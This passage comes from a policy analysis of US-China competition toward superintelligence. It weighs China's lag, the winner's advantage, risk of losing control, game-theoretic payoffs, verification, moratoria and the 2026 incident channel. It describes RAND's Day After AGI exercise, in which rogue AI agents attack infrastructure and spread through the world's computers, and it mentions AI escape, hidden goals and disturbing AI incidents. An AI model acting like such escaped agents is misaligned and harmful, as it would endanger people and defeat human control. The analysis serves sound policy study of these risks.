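The examples so far used illustrative numbers, and changing one of them was often enough to turn a race into a pause. Researchers can now estimate some of these inputs. They have the best evidence on how far China is behind. The evidence on the chance of losing control comes from opinion surveys and some alarming incidents with systems much weaker than superintelligence. Governments' hopes and fears are even harder to measure, because the evidence is mostly speeches and policies.

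### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a lag of six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the same lag between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These figures may well rest on the same test scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

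Other estimates of the lag range from three to nine months. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. By November, Tom's Hardware thought the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

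The gap looks very different in percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Yet in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, while the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28%.

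A percentage depends heavily on how hard the tests are. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 only $11.91. These results are useful to somebody who wants a website, but they are weak evidence of who is closer to superintelligence, because a test that most models pass can't separate the best from the good.

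A lag in months is the better input for a model of the race because it indicates roughly how soon the follower could reach the leader's current level. It still leaves out AI models that companies have built but not released.

### Chips, copying and theft

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, yet China lags by only half a year. One reason is that capability rises slowly with computing power. If each step up in capability took four times as much computing power, for example, a country with 16 times as much would be only two steps ahead.

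The other reason is that Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

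If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China down too. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, were limited, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests might even widen the true gap, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, but not for a long halt. If American progress stopped completely and China continued at half speed, China would close a gap of six and a half months in about thirteen months.

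Drafting also makes second place more attractive, which in the RAND model weakens the incentive to race.

American export controls are meant to keep the gap wide. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued in 2025 that DeepSeek and Huawei showed how hard it was to slow Chinese companies, let alone stop them. More recent evidence suggests that the controls have some effect. Zhipu, which makes GLM, has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But Washington also allows some sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under licence, so the controls may tighten or loosen with trade talks.

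The controls also create a risk that Beijing will take action against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might do so if it believed American companies were using those chips to get close to AGI.

The lag could also vanish suddenly if a rival stole the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months' work could raise them to four or five. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to run the stolen model and improve on it, but the risk of theft makes the lead a poor basis for a strategy that depends on staying ahead.

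### Whether China is racing at all

A country that is half a year behind may not be trying to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, all of which they thought would be quite unlikely in a real race. They also cited a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on its investments for the claim that it was racing to AGI.

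Some of this still holds. Most leading Chinese companies still publish their best models, which would be an odd way to seek a lasting monopoly but makes more sense for a company that is behind and wants users. A Cairo Review article opposing export controls adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to its armed forces. Outsiders can't easily check a claim that strong, and it concerns the companies rather than the army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, though an army can want that without wanting superintelligence.

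The main evidence on the other side is what Chinese companies say and how quickly they have caught up. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, but a company's plan is not national policy, and companies have commercial reasons to sound ambitious. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The United States has announced a race much more plainly. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it imperative that America and its allies win.

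China's behaviour fits a country determined not to fall far behind, and doesn't clearly fit one trying to reach superintelligence first. This distinction matters less than it seems, because the models depend on what China would do if the United States held back. A follower might then slow down without deciding to, because it had less to copy, or it might see an opportunity. In the RAND example with a shared danger of 3, Washington needed to be 53% confident that Beijing would hold back. Current evidence doesn't justify confidence that the probability is above or below that figure.

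Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing can itself change the probability, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race and may persuade it that mutual restraint was never possible.

### What winning would be worth

The case for a large winner's advantage rests on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for one country to take control of the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would bring one. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, they argue, dominance might require a very large lead, such as level 30 against level 15. People who want to race tend to imagine that some level will give whoever reaches it power over everyone below, including a rival one level down.

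Such a lead may be hard to get. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, it is easier to catch up than to pull ahead. Theft and sabotage could also narrow the lead. Military power still depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

The best reply is that AI may soon do much of the research that improves it, which could leave the follower much further behind in capability even if its lag in months stayed the same. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months. A country six and a half months behind then has about a third of the leader's capability. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave it with about one ninetieth.

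Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could lead to such a runaway, although the gains might shrink with each step. They respond that an intelligence explosion would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control, and that a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This is a good reason to expect fewer controlled victories, but it doesn't imply that the winner's advantage, which measures the value of a controlled victory, would be smaller.

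Their own payoffs show how much their conclusion depends on doubting that victory would bring dominance. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the added risks. They conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy only after they also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because victory may not bring dominance.

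That is correct, but only because of a tie. A country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way, and a country whose rival races does better by racing too. So a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. If racing alone were worth 2 instead, a country would hold back once it was more than 50% confident that its rival would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting weight on the exact numbers, and they suggest that extinction may be far worse than the table allows. Their argument depends on extinction being far worse, or on a bigger reduction in the value of winning.

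The United States has licensed sales of powerful chips to China, which a government would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that losing by a few months meant permanent subordination. This is indirect evidence that Washington values winning less than its speeches suggest, though it may instead have given in to companies that wanted the sales. Nobody has a way to measure how much the winner would take, and any value from 0.5 to 1 seems defensible on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.

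### The chance of losing control

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk for a country that races on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an earlier survey, respondents put the combined chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%.

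None of these figures measures the model's input, which is the added risk of losing control of AI when a particular country cuts corners. The share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance of disaster is not their average estimate. A bad outcome can also happen without any loss of control, for instance if a government misuses AI that obeys it. And the survey questions are about AI in general. The 15% is a reasonable placeholder between 5% and 31%, but the true value could be outside that range.

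El Financiero reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. Such incidents show that developers cannot fully predict the systems they already have, but they are weak evidence about superintelligence.

A company can investigate an incident only if it still has enough control to do so. Incidents that people managed to correct therefore can't show whether anybody could correct a superintelligence after it first misbehaved. The number of incidents also depends on how many systems are in use and how hard people look for problems, so it can rise while the systems become more reliable.

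More generally, incidents like these would probably occur whether or not superintelligence turned out to be controllable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it cannot be controlled. They think early incidents are 95% likely if it cannot be controlled and 80% likely if it can, since new technology tends to go wrong at first. Seeing the incidents should then raise their estimate that it cannot be controlled from 50% to only 54%.

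The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that most researchers expect current alignment methods to work only up to a certain level of capability, and that no evidence can be decisive until much stronger systems exist. A year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that stronger systems will be safe. The incidents are better evidence about the developers, since they show how much risk companies take when rushed.

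The argument that racing raises the risk, whatever the starting level, is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that a race doubles the speed of development, which gives researchers half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in safety research, before the next one replaces it. They also point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one.

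This partly answers a common defence of racing, that safety research needs advanced systems to study. Researchers may need such systems, but they also need time to study them. The defence would still hold if more capable systems sped up safety research enough to more than make up for the time lost to the race.

Loss of control is also only part of what the RAND model includes in its shared danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

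- Someone could use obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country could start a preventive war.
- A succession of smaller shocks could bring society down.
- People could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer ran anything.

Solving alignment would not by itself prevent any of these five dangers. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. But they are probably not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, for example, that misuse becomes more likely if AI is easy to control.

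### What the two governments fear

Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost of losing control is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a poll that year, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. In a 2025 poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Biden administration issued an order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and several governments set up safety institutes.

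This evidence shows that more people are worried about AI. But the polls are American, the Biden administration has left office, and a person can be very worried about AI while fearing Chinese dominance even more. The model depends on how the two fears compare, which hardly any of this evidence shows.

President Trump seems to worry more about falling behind than about losing control. In November 2026 he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the same article, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more cautious, saying that the two countries will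 go on competing but have to manage shared risks.

Xi Jinping's view is harder to establish. According to Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting mentions this. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have also begun an official dialogue on superintelligence. Both steps are easy to take, and neither requires anyone to slow down. According to El Financiero, neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to slow down.

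The lab leaders sound more alarmed than the politicians. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to pace itself, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

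Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, although Amodei's rule sounds precise. People there implicitly assumed that a larger lead was always better. She argues that a year of test scores showing China behind has reassured nobody, because people worry about advantages the tests might miss. If she is right, the relevant capability gap is the one leaders believe exists. A leader who is nine months ahead but believes the lead is three months will act as if it were three.

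### The Day After exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of "Day After AGI", a RAND exercise that tried to simulate how a government would react to a real loss of control. The runs took place over two months from spring 2025 and involved about 50 people in all, including current and former officials as well as analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

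The scenario was set about a year ahead. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks hit other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories. The agents have not communicated, and their motives are unknown.

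The players' preferred response depended above all on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They recognised that they couldn't do both, because a country mobilising against China could hardly ask for its close cooperation.

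Uncertainty made the players more aggressive. They said they would favour stronger action to prevent further attacks if they didn't know whether more were coming. They found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But many thought the United States had neither a plan nor the means to respond to a rogue AI that had already spread this far.

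The exercises suggest that even a severe accident might not raise both countries' fear of losing control. The government that suffered it might spend the first week believing that its rival had attacked. The accident could then start a war, although optimists hope that such a warning would prevent one.

The exercises are better at revealing problems than at predicting behaviour. There were only four runs, with small changes between them, and only seven participants held or had held the most senior posts. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had its own suspicions. Players also learned in the second turn who was responsible, whereas a real government might never be sure.

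### Which inputs change the result

The threshold model of Roussel and colleagues can test how much these uncertainties matter. Its capability gap has no unit, so a lag in months has to be converted. In the model, racing alone is worth 0.15 on the capability scale. Nobody has measured how much time safety work takes, so the base case here assumes that cutting corners on safety would save a country six and a half months. That equals China's current lag, so the gap is also 0.15. If cutting corners saved only three months, the same lag would be a gap of about 0.33.

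The other base values are a winner's advantage (*W*) of 1, a cost of loss of control (*C*) of 2, a technological uncertainty (σ) of 0.1 and a 15% chance that a racing country loses control if it finishes first. Each row of the table changes one of these values and uses the thresholds derived earlier. The rows that change the risk leave the speed gained by racing unchanged. The last column gives the overall chance of losing control.

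| What changes | New value | World | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | – | Preemption | 15% |
| China's lag | 0 months, after a theft | Trust | 0% or 15% |
| China's lag | 3 months | Preemption | 15% |
| China's lag | 9 months | Subversion | 5% |
| China's lag | 13.5 months | Subversion | 2% |
| Winner's advantage | 0.8 | Subversion | 7.5% |
| Winner's advantage | 0.5 | Safe Harmony | 0% |
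| Risk when racing | 5% | Preemption | 5% |
| Risk when racing | 20% | Subversion | 10% |
| Risk when racing | 31% | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| *C* for both countries | 1 | Preemption | 15% |
| *C* for both countries | 3 | Subversion | 7.5% |
| *C* for both countries | 5 | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| *C* for the United States only | 4 | Subversion | 7.5% |
| *C* for China only | 4 | Trust | 0% or 15% |
| Technological uncertainty | 0.05 | Preemption | 15% |
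| Technological uncertainty | 0.2 | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| The loser carries on | Both finish, and nobody can contain an escape | Safe Harmony | 0% |

In the base case both countries race, but varying almost any one input within its plausible range can change that result. Even China's lag, the best-measured input, is too uncertain to settle it. Current estimates of the lag run from three months to nine, and the mutual race ends when it passes about seven and a half months, because the United States then has enough of a lead to pause whatever China does.

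However, a wider lead never produces a mutual pause with these inputs, because the country that is behind keeps racing. Both governments pause only if the prize is smaller, luck matters more, or the danger is more likely or more severe. A wider lead can even undo a mutual pause. At a winner's advantage of 0.7, both countries pause when China is six and a half months behind, but China races when it is nine months behind.

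The effect of fear also depends on which government feels it. A mutual pause becomes possible if only Chinese leaders come to see a loss of control as twice as bad, because at this gap only China has a reason to break one. If only American leaders do, the United States pauses and China keeps racing. Most of the evidence of rising fear comes from the United States, where fear does less to make a mutual pause possible.

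The zeros in the last column depend on the assumption that careful development is perfectly safe, so they are better read as the lowest risks in the table than as forecasts. The last row changes only what happens after somebody wins, not any of the measurements.

### Countries are not single players

Every row of the table models the United States and China as single actors, each with one set of values. Abraham and colleagues do the same when they assume that countries guide their companies' choices. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the real situation as a set of "nested games". An American president who faces an election every four years may prefer a quick success to a policy that protects the country over decades.

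Giving less weight to the harm from a loss of control can reverse the result. Suppose a loss of control would be bad enough to give the United States and China a true *C* of 4, at which both would pause in the base case. If each government gave that harm only half as much weight, because it would probably happen after the present leaders had gone, both would act as though *C* were 2 and race, even though racing would be against both countries' interests.

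The American side is already divided. Three leading developers have backed some kind of slowdown, while the president opposes restrictions and at least one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models and might resist if security officials wanted to ban those models. The developers also have mixed motives. El Financiero notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars as they prepare to sell shares to the public, which makes it harder for them to promise slower progress.

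China is also divided, though outsiders see less of its divisions. Its technology companies want customers, its army wants faster decisions, and its leaders may want to keep control of AI and avoid depending on American chips. A single *C* for "China" averages over people with unequal power. The most useful estimate would be that of whoever could order a halt, but in both countries it is unclear who that is and whether the companies would obey.

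## Testing what would make restraint stable

With the best current estimates, Roussel and colleagues' model ends in a mutual race because China, which is behind, would break a pause under which it would probably lose. A remedy has to change one of the quantities behind that result, or what each government believes about the other. This section's examples from the model start from the same illustrative base case: a Chinese lag of six and a half months, a winner's advantage of 1, a harm of 2 from loss of control, and a 15% chance that a racing winner loses control.

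### Sharing the gains

A country has less reason to race if it will get a good share of what the winner gains. In Tan's model, leading is worth (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I* more than following, where *S* is the follower's share and *I* is the cost of deployment. If the split is equal, the first term is zero and only the cost is left, so neither country would deploy just to get ahead of the other.

A smaller share may be enough. With Tan's *I* at 1 and π at 0.8, as before, removing the incentive to preempt takes a follower's share of about 34% when AGI is worth 4 and about 46% when it is worth 15. The more AGI is worth, the larger the share the winner has to promise, and the more it would gain by breaking that promise.

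Bova and colleagues found that in a wide range of cases companies gain by joining a Windfall Clause, which is a promise of this kind, and that they gain most when the race is most dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives away its winnings while a rival keeps its own. The benefit depends on how much the competitors value the causes that receive the money. In the earlier example of two bitter enemies, giving away half the prize raised the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. If both valued the good causes only half as much as winning, it would rise only to 0.45.

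Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong their rivals were. This finding is encouraging, but it only covers the period before anyone has won. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state with a controlled superintelligence would find it even easier to ignore its promises, which is an example of Powell's commitment problem.

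A promise from the winner can make restraint stable even if the laggard isn't certain the winner will keep it. In the base case, China would keep to a mutual pause if it expected the winner's advantage to be below about 0.7. If the United States promised to lower its advantage from 1 to 0.5, China would keep to the pause as long as it thought the United States was at least 58% likely to keep that promise.

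Paying in advance needs less trust. China's expected payoff in the base case is 0.18 from a mutual pause and 0.28 from racing alone, so it would need a little over 0.09 to stay in the pause. The United States gets 0.82 from a mutual pause and 0.52 from racing alone, so it could afford the payment. It would have to pay in instalments, or China could take the money and then race. Paying in chips would be awkward because they would also help China catch up. In this example, China would still be tempted to race until its lag fell to about six weeks.

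American policy is moving away from sharing. In November 2026 President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he wanted to sell China only older chips and said he would accept selling it none.

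### Making the deploying country pay

Private liability would impose an extra loss on the country that deploys. Unlike the loss from the shared catastrophe in Tan's model, this loss would not cancel out. If it were 20, as large as the shared loss, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and countries would have no reason to preempt anywhere in Tan's original suicide region. A country whose rival was waiting would deploy only if AGI was worth more than 11.25, which is the social planner's threshold, because it would be weighing the harm to both countries.

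A payment to the other country would be twice as effective as a fine paid to nobody, because it makes leading less attractive and following more attractive. A payment of 10 would therefore also raise the preemption threshold to 6.25.

Such fines would be hard to enforce against countries. A court can order a company to pay, and a government can require the company to buy insurance, but no court can make the United States or China pay against its will. If a fine of 20 had only an even chance of being enforced, the threshold would fall back to 3.75, and a country that valued AGI at 4 would preempt after all. The two governments could deposit assets with a third country beforehand, but they are unlikely to hand over anything close to the possible damage, and the worst accidents might leave nobody to collect.

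A claimant would also have to show whose system did the damage. The players in the Day After exercises could not do that in the first week, and a government under attack might not wait for a court to decide. Liability is therefore a more promising way for each government to restrain its own companies than for the governments to restrain each other. It could fail even at home, because a government that wants its companies to win may protect them from lawsuits.

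### Limiting computing power

A binding limit on both countries' computing power would reduce what either could gain by cutting corners. In the RAND model, it would raise *x*, the chance that a careful country still finishes first. If the limit halved the time that cutting corners saves in the base case and left the risk unchanged, a reckless China would still usually finish behind a careful United States. A mutual pause would then be the only stable outcome.

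Export controls are a different remedy because they limit only one country. They widen the gap, and in the base case a wider gap leads the United States to pause while China carries on. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China could again restrict rare earth exports, which would wreck the trade truce.

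Control over the supply of chips may also become less useful over time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy and was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump acknowledged that China would make chips itself if America refused to sell them. As Chinese chips improve, a limit on China's computing power will depend more on China's consent.

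Better algorithms could weaken even a limit on computing power that both countries respected. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much effective computing after three years. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each new negotiation would give either one a chance to walk out.

### Seeing that the other side is holding back

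Verification is meant to raise *t*, each government's estimate of the chance that its rival is holding back. It doesn't change the prize or the danger. How good it needs to be depends on how far *t* is below the level needed for stable restraint.

Suppose Washington is 40% confident that China is holding back, and inspectors then visit and find nothing wrong. For simplicity, assume that they never accuse an innocent country. The table shows what share of violations the inspectors must be able to catch for their clean report to be reassuring enough. It uses the RAND example, in which accelerating is worth 1.6 before the shared danger *c* is subtracted.

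| Shared danger *c* | Confidence needed to hold back | Share of violations inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No amount is enough | No share is enough |
| 2 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 42% |
| 10 | 16% | None, since 40% is already enough |

Fairly poor inspections can therefore be useful if both governments are afraid enough. When *c* is 1, even perfect inspections fail in a single round, but in the repeated game they can still help a country punish a cheater quickly.

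Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues concluded in the Oxford Martin School report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology. Existing methods would be enough for some agreements, while others would first need substantial investment in developing and testing new methods.

How hard an agreement is to verify depends heavily on what it forbids. Inspectors can count the chips in a known data centre. It is harder to establish what the chips are computing without exposing commercial or military secrets, and harder still to find a data centre that a government has hidden. Inspecting chips would not reveal a better algorithm that researchers had kept secret.

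Small violations are a particular problem because they can benefit the violator even when open racing wouldn't. An inspector might notice a forbidden training run but would struggle to tell whether a developer had cut its safety tests slightly short. This is a reason to prefer a crude rule that inspectors can check over a more sensible one that they can't.

Inspections also have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. Inspections near the end of the race might set off the breakout sprint that Tan fears, so the two countries would be safer starting them early and agreeing in advance on what happens when a violation is found.

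### Stopping altogether

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could be safe and controllable. Such a prohibition goes further than the "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, in which careful development continues and somebody eventually wins.

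A full moratorium depends heavily on each side expecting the other to comply, because a country that stops alone has no chance of finishing first. In one version of their model, a country that races alone is certain to finish. Suppose the two countries are level in that version, and each considers a world without ASI half as good as winning. When *C*, the cost of losing control, is 3, each should comply if it is at least 81% confident that the other will. The threshold falls to 52% when *C* is 5 and 27% when it is 10. At the base-case value of 2, even certainty that the other will comply is not enough.

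Unequal countries need different amounts of confidence in each other. With *C* at 5 and China six and a half months behind, the United States needs to be 63% confident that China will comply, while China needs to be only 28% confident that the United States will. The United States has more to lose by stopping alone because it would probably win if the moratorium failed and both countries raced.

The end of a moratorium could be as dangerous as the beginning. If both countries knew the end date, restraint could unravel, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. The Statement avoids this by setting conditions instead of a date. But somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and the leading country would want that decision made sooner than the lagging country would. Both might also use the moratorium to stockpile chips and train staff, which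 would make the race faster when it resumed.

Neither government is close to accepting such a ban, and Trump opposes any rule that would stifle the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers any AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Surviving the race, or winning a lead first

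If the United States and China cannot reach an agreement, the United States could try to make the race less dangerous for itself. Frelinger and Mueller designed "AGI Rideout", a strategy of resilience and defence, for this purpose. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They take inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

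In the models, a country that can ride out its rival's victory has a smaller winner's advantage. If the winner's advantage fell below about 0.83 for the United States alone, the United States would pause whatever China did. China would still race, because its own fear of losing would be unchanged. A mutual pause requires China's figure to fall below about 0.7, so the United States would benefit if China became more resilient too. The details of Rideout therefore matter, because a defence that China mistook for preparation to attack would increase its fear of losing.

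Resilience is less helpful against an escaped system, which no threat of retaliation would deter. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would be worth having because it would reduce the damage from an escape, but it would also lower *C* and the fear that gives countries a reason to pause.

A rival view is that the United States should win a clear lead before negotiating. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China would accept a deal once it saw it could not win, and that the United States should then offer it a share of the benefits. Two observations by American analysts fit this view. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates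 any cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. A wider lead can reduce the payment needed to secure China's agreement to pause, though it doesn't make China pause by itself. The table compares the smallest payment that would keep China in a mutual pause with the largest payment the United States would still gain from making.

| China's lag | Smallest payment China would accept | Largest payment the US would make |
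|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 6.5 months | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 13 months | 0.05 | 0.19 |

At today's lag the price is close to its peak, and doubling the lag would cut it by almost half. But the United States could already afford the price, so it doesn't need to wait for the lag to grow. Waiting would mean more months of racing, during which one country could lose control. A laggard also has the most reason to attack when its rival's lead looks likely to become permanent.

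The problem would remain even if the United States finished first, because China would be free to continue and a Chinese system could still escape or threaten American nuclear forces. The United States would have to be sure that China had stopped. Unless it planned to use force, it would need a defeated and frightened China to accept much the same inspections that would have made a pause possible.

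### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have agreed to much less. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

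Talks began again in September 2026. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. But China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the consultations.

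Trump and Xi endorsed the results at their Washington summit later that month. The White House described the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about SI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two arrangements but called the technology AI. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use "SI", Trump's term.

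The more important difference is over what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not drift towards global governance. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that, two days after the American text appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to use the dialogue but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. A narrow channel for emergencies suits both positions, because neither government has to accept the other's view of what should come next.

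The fact sheet does not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who will staff the line on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

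Triolo also explained that before anybody can use the channel, each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. Otherwise a government might first hear of an American or Chinese accident from its victim.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

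The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the leaders' unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

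The two governments then scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They prepared it through the same channels they use for trade disputes. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors but also exposes it to quarrels over chips and minerals, and the trade truce expires in January.

### What a channel can stabilise

An incident channel mainly serves crisis stability. It would be most useful in a case like the Day After exercises, where the players' response depended on whom they blamed. Military crisis communications have the same purpose, and the governments agreed in September to speed up work on them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

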